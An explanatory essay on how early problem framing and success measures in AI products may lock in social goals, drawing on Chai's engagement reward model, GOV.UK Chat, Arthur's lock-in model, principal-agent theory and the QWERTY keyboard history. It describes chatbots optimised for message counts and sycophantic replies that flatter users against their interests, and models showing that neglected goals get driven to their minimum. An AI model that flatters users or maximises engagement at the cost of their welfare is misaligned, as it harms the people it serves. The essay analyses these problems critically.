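# Problem framing in AI development and the lock-in of social goals

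## Problem framing, success measures and lock-in

Problem framing, in the development of artificial intelligence (AI), is the decision about what problem a system should solve, for whom, and what counts as success. Developers usually make this decision early, often before anyone has adapted a model for the job. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can keep a lonely person company, draft a contract or explain a tax rule. Somebody has to choose the use, find someone to pay for it, and pick a number to measure its success. Does that early choice determine which social goals the system ends up serving? And does changing it later cost too much, a condition that economists call lock-in?

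Data scientists faced a smaller version of this problem before chatbots were common. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) uses the term "problem formulation" for turning a real-world problem into a prediction task. In its example, a bank wants to lend to creditworthy people but cannot measure creditworthiness directly, so its analysts predict the chance that an applicant will miss a loan payment. The missed payment is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe an employer who wants personable sales staff but cannot say how to measure "personable", and so uses predicted sales figures instead. The hiring system then looks for people who will sell a lot, who may not be personable.

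Analysts can also miss a proxy's flaws when they test a model against the same proxy. Passi and Barocas point out that arrest records give a racially biased picture of who commits crimes. A model trained on those records picks up the bias, and analysts who test it against more arrest records will find it accurate.

### From a purpose to a reward signal

With a chatbot, the translation has four steps. An organisation starts with a broad purpose, such as helping people through conversation, and decides on a kind of product. It then adopts a success measure, the number it uses to judge the product, such as the share of users who return daily. Finally, its engineers build a reward signal, the score they use in training to make some of the model's responses more likely and others less likely.

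Suppose three organisations start from the same language model and the same broad purpose. One offers it as a free companion and sells advertising, another sells it to firms as a work assistant, and the third, a government department, uses it to answer questions about public services.

Luis Rijo (2026), in *Explaining companion chatbot*, describes a companion as a product with a persistent character and a continuing relationship, whereas a session with a general assistant ends once it has answered a question. If advertisers pay, every extra minute is a chance to show another advertisement, so time in the app and return visits are the obvious things to count. Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, has given an unusually frank account of turning such measures into a reward signal. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding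 Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, assumed that a social chatbot exists to engage and entertain. They most wanted to raise retention, the share of new users who come back on, say, the thirtieth day. Because that takes a month to measure, they used a faster proxy, the average number of messages a user sends in a session. They then turned the proxy into a label on each reply. In the simplest version, a reply scored 1 if the user wrote back and 0 if the conversation stopped there. A second, smaller model learned from these labels to predict how likely the user was to continue after any new reply.

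Chai's engineers used this score to choose between replies, not to retrain the chatbot. The chatbot drafted several replies, four in the early tests, and the app sent the one with the highest score. In live tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations were up to 70 per cent longer and retention was more than 30 per cent higher than with the same chatbot without the scoring. Selecting replies this way put the same kind of pressure on what users saw as training would have, and the company planned to use the score for training next.

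A firm that buys a work assistant has no use for long conversations. Sarah Friar, in OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), urges finance chiefs to look past the number of seats and active users and count the work that gets done. She divides the total cost of the work, including staff time on review and retries, by the number of tasks that met the quality bar. If a firm spends $600 on a hundred contract reviews and sixty pass, each success costs $10. A more expensive model that costs $800 and passes all hundred lowers that to $8. A reward signal based on the same idea would score a response by whether the code passed its tests, or whether the lawyer accepted the draft unchanged. Friar's scorecard is advice to customers, and OpenAI's own measures for ChatGPT are more mixed. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company played down time spent and clicks but said that it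 does track whether people return.

The public service more or less exists already. The British government's digital team launched GOV.UK Chat in its phone app in May 2026. The chatbot runs on Claude, Anthropic's family of models, which businesses also buy for office work. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) sets out six criteria for success. Answers should stick to the official guidance that the system has retrieved, address the question, be accurate and leave out nothing necessary. The system should also perform consistently and carry little risk of inappropriate content. The criteria don't include time spent in the app. According to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), the chatbot also doesn't attempt to give advice, which would limit its use as a companion.

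The GOV.UK Chat team describes no reward training. Its engineers steer the model by writing instructions, controlling which pages it receives, and filtering both questions and answers. The team's criteria for success still shape the system. In the pilots reported in the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), answers took 10.7 seconds on average, and satisfaction rose when researchers simulated faster ones. The team kept accuracy as its first priority, having raised it from 76 to 90 per cent. A company that depended on return visits might well have taken the same result as a reason to make answers faster.

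Real projects do not always follow the four steps in order. Passi and Barocas argue that the available data and methods shape the problem as much as the goals do. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) similarly observe in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that people often choose what to model implicitly, through the data they happen to be able to get. Chai's labels fit this pattern, since any chat app can record who wrote back, but its logs don't show whether users have become less lonely.

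Selbst and colleagues also warn of a "framing trap", which is the failure to model the whole system in which a social goal has to hold. Their example is a court tool that predicts whether a defendant will miss a hearing. Its designers may guarantee that the scores treat racial groups alike, but judges decide who goes to jail, and they follow the scores inconsistently. A score for single chatbot replies has the same limitation, because most of the good or harm the product does happens after the user stops using it.

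### Engagement, preference and welfare

Engagement is user behavior that a platform can count, such as clicks, replies, time spent and return visits. A revealed preference is one that observers infer from a person's actions, and a stated preference is one the person reports when asked. Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person, which may differ from either kind of preference.

Suppose a nurse with an early shift opens a companion app at nine in the evening, planning to complain about her sister for twenty minutes. The replies are warm, most of them end with a question, and she closes the app at twenty past eleven. The company's log records 140 minutes and ninety messages. An analyst who infers preferences from behaviour concludes that she wanted a long conversation, since nobody made her stay. When asked to rate one reply, she gives it four stars out of four because it took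 her side. She sleeps five hours and wakes up surer than before that her sister should apologise, even though her sister was right.

Engagement, revealed preference and stated preference all indicate success here, but her welfare has gone down. Asking people is the usual remedy for relying on clicks, but sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, earned her sincere four-star rating. Her answer also depends on when she is asked, and at breakfast she might have said that she wished she had stopped at 9.20. For somebody recently widowed, the same 140 minutes could be the best part of the week, and the log would look identical.

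Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) modeled this gap mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They assumed a platform that aims only to make its users happy but can observe only what they do. The platform is like a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

In the model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and welfare is what the reflective side gets. After each item (a post or video in the original, though it could also be a chatbot's reply), the user still has some use for more with probability q. With probability p, the item appeals to the impulsive side, and the user then goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. A useful item is worth v on average. Every item, useful or not, takes up time that would be worth W if spent elsewhere. An average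 session therefore contains 1/(1 − q) useful items followed by p/(1 − p) surplus ones.

Suppose q = 0.9, v = 2 and W = 1. With nothing to tempt the impulsive side (p = 0), the user stays for ten items and comes out 10 points ahead. At p = 0.9 the session nearly doubles to nineteen items, but the user comes out only 1 point ahead. At p = 0.95 the session would last twenty-nine items and leave the user 9 points worse off, so the reflective side, which decides whether to open the app, stays away. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey". Longer sessions can also benefit the user. If p is zero and q rises to 0.95, the user stays for twenty items and gains 20 points. An analyst who sees only session lengths would struggle to distinguish this session from the nineteen-item one, even though the user gains twenty times as much.

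Users can push back against a platform's algorithm, but it takes effort. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes a listener who wants calm music while working, on a platform that earns more the longer autoplay runs. Suppose lively songs keep the listener going for twelve tracks and calm ones for four. Even if the listener accepts every calm suggestion, the algorithm does better with lively songs until the listener rejects more than two thirds of them.

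The work assistant and the public service also have gaps. A firm can complete many reports that nobody needed. GOV.UK Chat can give a correct answer to someone who needed an adviser with access to their file. Some pilot users asked for such an adviser, which the service could not provide. Its stated-preference figures are encouraging, with 73 per cent of surveyed app users finding it useful and 64 per cent satisfied, but they seem to rest on only 45 responses.

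### Four claims

The worry that an early framing fixes the goals of an AI system contains four separate claims.

1. *The framing selects the measure.* Chai and GOV.UK Chat fit this, since one company counted messages and the other team checked facts against official guidance. Two cases prove little. The claim would be in trouble if organisations with very different purposes ended up watching the same numbers, or if the data that happened to be lying around explained the measure better than the purpose did.

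2. *The measure steers the system's behaviour.* Chai's live tests are good evidence for this, because the scoring was the difference between the groups. The outcomes were conversation length and retention, however, so the gains could reflect happier users or more nights like the nurse's. Steering should also be weaker where staff read the conversations and overrule the numbers, as the GOV.UK team says it tries to do.

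3. *The early choice becomes costly to reverse.* This is the claim of lock-in, and it needs the most care, because almost any old decision looks inevitable afterwards.

4. *People outside the company should have a say in it.* No experiment can settle a claim about what ought to happen, but the facts about reversal matter to it. If a company can change course cheaply, outsiders can object after launch and still get somewhere. If it cannot, a say that comes after launch is worth much less. Somebody could also accept that a choice is fully reversible and still want a vote on it, because of what happens to people in the meantime.

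### What would show lock-in

Path dependence is a process in which earlier events affect which outcomes remain likely or easy to achieve later. Lock-in is the strong form, in which switching takes so much money or effort that people do not adopt an available alternative they prefer. One common explanation is increasing returns, where each new adopter makes a technology more attractive to the next.

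A purpose can persist without being locked in. Since the first prototype in July 2023, the GOV.UK team has replaced the software around its chatbot but kept the purpose, which is to answer questions using government guidance. That would count as lock-in only if somebody had wanted a better purpose and found the change too hard to make. The team designed the system so that the underlying model is easy to replace, and it keeps the choice of model under review. Since one layer of a product can be easy to change and another hard, anyone who claims lock-in has to specify the layer.

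Popularity is a separate measure of success. Character.ai, a companion app that began carrying advertising in mid-2025, had about 12 million monthly users, and active users spent some 120 minutes a day on it. Rijo (2026) takes these figures from the chief executive's declaration to a bankruptcy court in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*. By August 2026, advertising made up nearly half of the company's revenue, but it was still losing $8–9 million a month. CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) that families had sued, alleging that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the app. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company warned that it would wind the platform down unless it received a suitable bid. It received one of over $32 million, and the app will keep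 running under a new owner, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

Two hours of daily use did not make the business financially secure. The rescue doesn't prove lock-in either, since the buyer may simply expect to make money from companions. The company also changed part of its framing under pressure. Over several months from October 2025, it barred users under 18 from open-ended chat, which changed whom the product was for.

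A convincing case for lock-in starts with a better alternative that existed at the time and identifies who preferred it. Suppose users would be better off with an AI companion that ends conversations at ten at night, but the company prefers one that keeps talking because it sells more advertising. The company keeps that design because its interests differ from its users' interests, not because it is locked in, so making the switch cheaper would not change its mind.

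Lock-in also requires a switching cost that someone can measure or at least estimate. For an advertising-funded companion, this might include contracts with advertising networks and the loss of users who would leave if their favourite character changed. Replacing data may cost more. Chai's scoring model kept improving as its training set grew from 62,000 examples to 24 million, so a company that moved to a measure it had never recorded would have to start collecting again. The total cost must then be compared with the gain from switching. If a new measure would be worth an extra $1 million a year for five years and the change costs $8 million, the cost explains why the company stays, which fits the definition of lock-in. If the change costs $2 million and the company still does not move, something else is holding it back, perhaps habit or managers who do not believe the estimate.

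Failed attempts to change are useful evidence because they can show both that managers wanted a different measure and what made switching hard. Managers may try a new measure, then go back because contracts, code and sales targets all depend on the old one. But attempts also fail because the new idea was bad, and a company that drops a new measure because its users hated it is not thereby locked in. Internal documents and interviews are therefore more useful here than a list of abandoned projects, because they can show why the company went back.

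## Formal models of persistence and of neglected goals

Economists have mostly studied persistence in whole markets, where thousands of buyers choose separately and nobody is in charge, rather than in single companies. Their models show what would have to be true for an early choice to last, and related models show what happens to goals that nobody rewards. Researchers can check whether a model's conditions hold, but the model itself is not evidence about any particular company.

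### How a small lead becomes permanent

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) begins with an imaginary island where everybody gets a car at about the same time. Drivers may use either side of the road and have no preference. Once one side gets ahead by chance, newcomers have a good reason to join it, so a dog running into the road on the first morning might determine which side wins.

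The economist Brian Arthur turned this story into a model, and the published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), became the usual reference on lock-in. Two technologies, A and B, compete for people whose old equipment wears out at unpredictable times. Each person picks one when the time comes and keeps it. Half the people start out preferring A and half start out preferring B, but each technology gets better as more people use it. For somebody who prefers B, the payoffs are:

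- from A: a + s × (number who have already chosen A)
- from B: b + s × (number who have already chosen B)

Here b is larger than a, and s is the benefit that each earlier adopter adds. This person switches to A when a + s·nA is greater than b + s·nB. Moving the terms around gives the tipping condition:

nA − nB > (b − a)/s

Suppose A is initially worth 6 and B is worth 10 to someone who prefers B, and each earlier adopter of an option adds 0.5 to its value. The tipping point is then a lead for A of 4/0.5 = 8 adopters. With twenty people on A and twelve on B, both options are worth 16 to this person. One more adopter for A breaks the tie, and people who prefer B begin choosing A. Those who prefer A choose it too, so every newcomer now adds to its lead.

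Which technology gets that far depends on whose equipment happens to wear out first. Each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. If both groups are equally attached to their favourites, the market tips after 81 adopters on average, and each technology wins half the time. If the people who prefer A instead gain twice as much from each earlier adopter as the others do, they switch to B sooner, once it leads by more than 4, and A wins only five times in fourteen.

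Intervening later also requires a larger subsidy. Before the market tips, a subsidy of 1 for B moves the tipping point from a lead of 8 for A to a lead of 10. Once A leads by 20, the subsidy has to exceed 6 to win over even a person who prefers B, and at a lead of 100 it has to exceed 46. Arthur concludes that small taxes and subsidies have no effect after the market has tipped, while a subsidy large enough to work may drive out the other technology.

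All of this requires increasing returns. If a technology becomes more expensive as more people adopt it, like hydroelectric power once the good dam sites run out, people turn to the less popular option and the two share the market.

### Which mistakes could somebody have avoided?

A market can tip towards the worse technology. In an example from Arthur's 1989 article, the first adopter gets 10 from A and only 4 from B, so everybody picks A, although B would be the better choice for a market of more than thirty people. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, accept that early choices can last but doubt that this shows markets making avoidable mistakes. They sort path dependence into three degrees:

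- *First-degree:* the early choice lasts and does no harm. Someone who happened to part their hair on the left as a child still does.
- *Second-degree:* people come to regret the choice, but nobody could have known better when they made it.
- *Third-degree:* somebody knew, or could have found out, that another path was better, and there was a workable way to take it, but people did not take it.

Only third-degree path dependence involves an avoidable error, and Liebowitz and Margolis think it is rare. Suppose buyers know the payoffs in Arthur's example and expect a large market. Each can see that B will end up better and that everyone else can see it too, so they choose B. If nobody knows the payoffs, choosing A is a mistake that nobody could have foreseen. An avoidable error requires someone who knows that B is better but fails to profit from knowing it.

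If someone owns B, they should be able to profit from its advantage. Liebowitz and Margolis recast the example as two sites competing to attract firms, each with a single landowner who can offer cheap leases to the first arrivals and recover the cost from later ones. If a hundred firms are expected, the owner of site A could profitably spend up to 1,450 on these discounts and the owner of site B up to 2,090, so the owner of the better site can outbid the other.

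This argument depends on the owner being able to collect the gains. It fits a work assistant fairly well, because a firm that gets more contracts reviewed per dollar will pay for the improvement, but it fits a free companion app badly. A companion that says goodnight at ten may be worth a lot to a nurse with an early shift, but advertisers won't pay the app's owner for helping her sleep. Unless she pays for it herself, the owner of the better design has no extra income to outbid anyone with.

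Liebowitz and Margolis also treat the cost of switching as a real cost. A company that would have to spend $8 million to gain $5 million is locked in by the definition used so far, but in their terms it is right not to switch. If the same switch were worth another $10 million to users, society would gain $7 million overall, but the company would still refuse. Its refusal would count as an avoidable error only if someone could find a workable way for users to pay for the switch, or for a regulator to require it, that cost less than that $7 million.

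### Change is easy before anyone knows what to change

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the timing problem in 1980. His own summary, which appears in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), is that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," and that by the time people can see the need, change has become expensive and slow. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why this tends to happen. A new technology is still changing shape, and its effects show up only after people have built it into products, used it at scale and arranged other things around it, so those other things then have to change as well.

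This looks like second-degree path dependence, in which nobody was to blame. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers cite the dilemma but skip Collingridge's advice on coping with it. Collingridge wanted decision-makers to prefer choices they could correct, keep several technical options open, and pick designs whose performance suffers little from mistakes. A system made of many small units is more flexible than one that depends on a few very large ones.

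A developer who cannot foresee a particular harm can still expect to be wrong about something. If a flexible design would have cost about the same, choosing a rigid one may have been an avoidable error even though the harm came as a surprise. For instance, a company that makes an AI companion app could ask a sample of users every month whether they regret the time they spent in it. The answers might be useless, but if message counts later turned out to be a poor measure, the company would already have years of data on an alternative. Liebowitz and Margolis would ask whether the survey looked worth its cost at the time.

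### Paying for one task out of two

Persistence would matter less if the original measure covered everything people cared about. Economists have long worried about measures that don't, usually with employees in mind. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected the bonus to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and clear speech.

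In the model, a worker divides effort between a task the employer can measure and another that the employer can't. A bonus for the measured task has a direct benefit and a hidden cost, because it draws effort away from the unmeasured one. If the worker doesn't mind financial risk, the formula for the best bonus comes down to:

bonus = value of measured work − (value of unmeasured work × amount displaced)

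Suppose an extra unit of basic skills is worth 10, an extra unit of critical thinking is worth 8, and each added unit of basic-skills teaching displaces half a unit of critical thinking. The best bonus is 10 − 8 × 0.5 = 6. If critical thinking were worth 25, the best bonus would be −2.5, so the school would do better to discourage test preparation. The two kinds of teaching can also help each other. If each added unit of basic-skills teaching instead raised critical thinking by half a unit, the best bonus in the original example would be 14.

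Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a stronger result about a builder remodelling a house. The homeowner can check whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure care or good advice, and a job done without care is worthless. An hour of work takes the builder the same effort whether it goes into speed or care. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads the builder to put every hour into finishing on time, so the homeowner does best to pay a fixed fee. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the client asks. Without that assumption, a fixed fee would buy nothing.

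They also point to real contracts that fit the theory. In American fast food, franchise holders keep at least 90 per cent of sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned stores usually get no bonus. A franchise holder who lets the store decline loses money later, so strong rewards for today's sales are less dangerous. The theory predicts this pattern, though other theories could also explain it.

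An AI developer sets incentives for both its staff and its model. Many staff, like the builder, care about users whether or not they are paid to. Training is different, because a reward signal changes the model only through what it scores. The closest equivalent to a fixed fee is to leave a measure out of training and steer the system by other means, as the GOV.UK Chat team does with its instructions and filters. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to someone else. A company could apply this by not paying a bonus for user retention to whoever looks after users' welfare.

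### Objectives with something missing

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) applies the problem to machines instead of employees. In its model, a designer cares about several attributes of the world but can include only some in the system's objective. More of any attribute is better, resources are limited, and the system keeps raising its score for as long as it can.

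Their first result is that if the system settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could score higher by reducing it slightly to increase a rewarded attribute, so it would not have settled.

To see the harm of neglecting a goal, suppose a team has 16 units of effort to divide between keeping users talking (x) and getting facts right (y). The value to users is √x + √y, so the first units of each help more than later ones, but the system's score is only x.

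| Effort on talk (x) | Effort on facts (y) | Score | Value to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 1 | 4.87 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 5.46 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 5.66 |
| 12 | 4 | 12 | 5.46 |
| 16 | 0 | 16 | 4.00 |

An even split is worth about 5.66 to users, and rewarding only x lowers that to 4. If a team starts with x = 1, the score and the value rise together until x reaches 8, so a pilot study would suggest that the score works well. After that, the value falls while the score keeps rising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern when they simulated a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. When the objective included only revenue and quality of engagement, the total value rose at first and then fell. It eventually fell whichever two attributes they rewarded.

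In the example the damage stops at 4, because effort on facts can't go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can grow without limit when two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which tends to happen when each attribute brings smaller benefits and larger costs as it grows. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low, as a user's health can, while there is a limit to how dull a feed can get. The theorem also assumes that optimisation never stops, but real companies run out of money or patience, and their staff sometimes overrule the numbers. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) places this work among proposals to reduce risk by limiting how strongly a system optimises.

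Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have a more hopeful result for objectives that can be revised. Suppose the designer checks the world regularly and each time rewards whichever attributes would now bring the most value. If the system wastes nothing and changes things slowly compared with how often the designer checks, every round leaves the designer better off until the attributes matter about equally. In the table, that means rewarding x up to 8 and then stopping. This requires the designer to see the attributes that the score leaves out and to be able to change the score at will. Omitting a goal therefore does limited damage while the objective stays easy to revise, but much more if the company's income depends on the old score.

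### Good intentions and long sessions

Kleinberg and colleagues assume a well-intentioned platform that can observe only what users do. In one case, the platform can change its content only by making it more "moreish", their word for appealing to the user's impulsive side rather than the reflective one. If a session starts with ten useful items and a gain of 10 points for the user, the platform can extend it to at most twenty items, where the user's gain is zero. If the content becomes any more moreish, the user stops coming, so the session length the platform observes rises steadily and then collapses.

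Moreish content can also be better content. Suppose a funnier chatbot is both harder to leave and more worth listening to. Let z, between 0 and 1, be the probability that a reply hooks the impulsive side, and let the average value of a useful item be 2 + 0.4z, with time worth 1 per item as before. The user's expected gain is:

(1 + 0.4z)/0.1 − z/(1 − z)

A little humour helps the user, and the gain is highest at z = 0.5, where the user stays for eleven items and comes out 11 points ahead. But sessions are longest at z ≈ 0.93, where the user stays for nearly twenty-four items and gains nothing. So a platform may be right to make its chatbot more entertaining at first, but it cannot tell from its own session data when to stop.

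The model leaves out habit and assumes that users correctly predict how a visit will go. Kleinberg and colleagues also treat the reflective side's wishes as the person's real interests, which is open to dispute because people are sometimes glad they stayed up late without planning to. Experiments that change a feed's objective and then ask people how they feel can test the idea more directly than session logs can.

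Being able to leave without losing anything protects the user here, and Arthur's model suggests how that protection might weaken. Suppose a user who left an app would lose 9 points a visit, because friends are there or because the companion has stored three years of conversations. The user would then keep using the app even if each visit left them up to 9 points worse off. In the original example, the platform could lengthen sessions to twenty-nine items before anyone quit.

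### Models of lock-in through AI use

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) explicitly extends Arthur's model to AI. In the model, people choose how much work to hand over to an AI system and how carefully to check its output. Each person adapts sensibly to their own experience, but together they can end up in what Hila calls sociotechnical lock-in, in which nobody checks much and shared standards of evidence decline.

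Hila models this outcome as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. Suppose six colleagues rely on one another's AI-drafted reports. Checking a report takes 3 points of effort and gives each of the six, including the checker, 1 point of reliability. If everyone checks one report, each ends up 3 points ahead. But anyone who skips the check saves 3 points and loses only 1, so nobody checks and they all get nothing.

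This mechanism differs from Arthur's and calls for a different remedy. A reward of just over 2 points for checking would work in the office however many people had already stopped, whereas the subsidy in Arthur's market has to grow with every new adopter. Hila's own remedies are better communication among users and institutional rules that commit people to checking. Hila expects these patterns to be only temporarily stable, since a user who catches too many errors will change strategy. This is milder than Arthur's lock-in, where nobody who arrives after the tipping point has any reason to choose differently. The paper's argument is theoretical, so whether real offices behave this way is an open question.

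Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study the user's own values. The three Google DeepMind researchers build on models of how opinions spread rather than on Arthur's. Each user has a personal assistant that keeps an estimate of the user's values. At every step, the assistant moves its estimate a fraction λ of the way towards the user's current values, and its advice pulls the user a fraction α of the way back towards the estimate. The user also moves a fraction w of the way towards the values that would suit present circumstances, which drift by an amount v.

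Leaving out friends and random exploration, the user's values eventually trail behind circumstances by a constant amount:

lag = (v/w) × (1 + α/λ)

With v = 0.01 and w = 0.1, a person without an assistant lags by 0.1. With an assistant whose pull is α = 0.2, the lag rises only to 0.14 if the assistant updates quickly (λ = 0.5). If it updates slowly (λ = 0.02), the lag rises to 1.1, eleven times the lag without an assistant.

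Tomašev and colleagues warn that an assistant whose influence on users' values never adapts can lock those values in this way, and they recommend more adaptive designs. They also describe "trust traps", in which users rely on an assistant because it agrees with them, and so may keep relying on it after both have fallen behind. The model needs a standard for which values suit the times, and by that standard someone who resists a bad social trend would count as lagging. The researchers say they intend no ethical judgement by the standard.

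### Where AI products may not fit

In Arthur's model each adopter chooses once, but a person who uses a chatbot can open a rival in another window, compare the answers and cancel a subscription at the end of the month. Organisations can switch too if they plan for it, as the GOV.UK team did when it made its underlying model easy to replace. Easy switching removes one barrier, but it doesn't help much where people need to move together. A driver on the island can easily change lanes, but it is dangerous to do so alone. Most people who use an assistant for tax questions don't need their friends to use the same one, but people who share characters, files or add-ons might need the same assistant as the people they share with. Leaving is also harder when an assistant has stored years of a person's history.

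Arthur also assumes that each product stays the same after purchase, so later improvements never reach earlier buyers. AI companies update their models for everybody, so a sensible buyer considers which company will improve fastest. This could make lock-in worse. Arthur notes that expectations about other people's choices can strengthen the tendency toward lock-in, because a product that everyone expects to win attracts more users, which helps it win.

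The basic model leaves out prices and strategy. AI companies can charge less than their costs to gain users, which is the kind of investment Liebowitz and Margolis had in mind, though a rich company can do this even with a mediocre product. Returns may also stop increasing. If each additional million training examples improves a scoring model like Chai's by less, a smaller rival can come close to the same quality. Arthur considers this case and finds that two technologies can share a market when their gains from adoption level off.

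Arthur's model is also hard to apply here because it is about products, while a success measure is something a company adopts internally. The model might still apply if the "adopters" are teams. Once the advertising staff and the engineers both report messages per session, the next team has a reason to report it too. But a chief executive can order every team to change measures on the same day, which is the coordination that drivers on the island lack. If a company still doesn't change its measure, coordination among its teams is probably not the main obstacle, and its contracts and sources of income are more likely explanations.

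Frequent retraining gives developers regular chances to revise the reward signal, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend. This helps only if the new signal measures something the old one missed. If an AI companion company retrains its model every month only on whether users wrote back, it still has no information about how well they slept.

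## Historical case studies: keyboards, reactors, radio and machine tools

Keyboard layout is the best-known historical example of lock-in and the one critics have attacked most. Nuclear reactors, radio and automated machine tools also had several workable options early on, but different people chose among them, and the choices lasted for different reasons.

### The typewriter keyboard

In the late 1860s Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, built a typewriter with its keys in alphabetical order. The letters sat on metal bars that swung up to strike the paper from below, and bars that rose in quick succession tended to jam. Since the typist couldn't see the print, a stuck bar might stamp the same letter repeatedly before anyone noticed. Sholes spent about six years improving the machine and rearranging its keys. In 1873 the arms maker Remington took over manufacturing, and within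 months its mechanics had more or less settled today's layout, called QWERTY after the first six letters of its top row.

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) used the keyboard's history to show economists how much a small early lead can matter. At the start of the 1880s, there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and buyers soon had other choices. Lucien Crandall's typewriter carried its letters on a revolving sleeve, so it had no typebars to jam. The makers of the Hammond and the Blickensderfer offered an "Ideal" keyboard whose main row, DHIATENSOR, had the letters for more than 70 per cent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main producers of machines without typebars began offering QWERTY too.

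David attributes QWERTY's dominance to touch typing, which developed in the late 1880s around the Remington keyboard. Offices wanted machines that typists already knew, and learners wanted to train on the machine that most offices had. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, because a typist could take the new skill to another firm. Manufacturers could change keyboards cheaply, so they adapted their machines to the typists, and QWERTY became the standard without anybody choosing it for the whole market.

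The lock-in of QWERTY was a mistake only if a better keyboard existed. David's candidate was the layout that August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented with W. L. Dealey in the 1930s. Wartime experiments by the US Navy had apparently shown that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse. *Typing Errors* (1996), their version of the argument for Reason magazine, describes their search for the Navy study, which academics kept citing but no library seemed to own. They finally found a copy at Dvorak International in Vermont.

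The Navy had retrained fourteen slow typists on Dvorak machines, and their average speed rose from 32 to 56 words a minute. Another eighteen practised on QWERTY and improved by 28 per cent, from 29 words a minute. But the report compared the Dvorak typists' first test with their last, while for the QWERTY typists it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Averaging the early tests hid much of the QWERTY typists' early progress and, Liebowitz and Margolis calculated, cut their measured gain by almost half. They also found that the Navy's top expert on time-and-motion studies during the war was Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak, who owned the patent on the Dvorak keyboard and, by one account, ran the experiment himself.

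That account comes from Earle Strong, who tested the keyboard for the US government's General Services Administration in the 1950s. Ten government typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on Dvorak. They then improved more slowly than ten matched typists who practised on QWERTY. The groups were small, and Strong did not test beginners, who have no old habits to unlearn. In another small study, at Western Electric in 1973, typists were 2.6 per cent faster after 104 hours of Dvorak training. At that rate, someone who types for four hours a day would need about four years to recover the training time, and 104 hours of extra QWERTY practice might have helped just as much.

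If Dvorak's advantage is this small, QWERTY is a poor example of a costly mistake. A beginner might do slightly better with Dvorak, but an experienced typist is right to stay with QWERTY. Computers let people change layouts without buying a new machine, but they still have to relearn how to type, and few have switched. Liebowitz and Margolis also doubt that QWERTY won by luck. Popular histories emphasize an 1888 contest in Cincinnati, which a touch typist won on a Remington. Liebowitz and Margolis found newspaper reports of many other contests around that time, and in early 1889 the reigning speed champion used a Caligraph, which had a different layout.

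A newer study, Galbraith and Kay's *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), examines why Sholes arranged the keyboard as he did. They read about 600 letters and documents from the inventors' circle and worked out which typebars sat side by side in the early machines. Sholes had put letters that rarely follow each other in English on neighbouring typebars. Typing a 145,000-word Mark Twain book would have raised neighbouring bars in succession 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout on the same machine. Because the typewriters of the 1870s jammed, QWERTY was much the better design for them. Galbraith and Kay also argue that the inventors kept their method a trade secret. The evidence for this is thinner, because the correspondence barely mentions the keyboard and the argument depends on interpreting that silence as secrecy.

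Their finding explains why QWERTY started, but the machines that needed it had largely disappeared by the 1920s. David's account of trained typists still offers a reason why the layout stayed. A success measure could also outlast the constraint that led to it. A chat app might count messages because its first version could record nothing else, and keep counting them long after it could ask users how they were doing.

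### Power stations from a submarine

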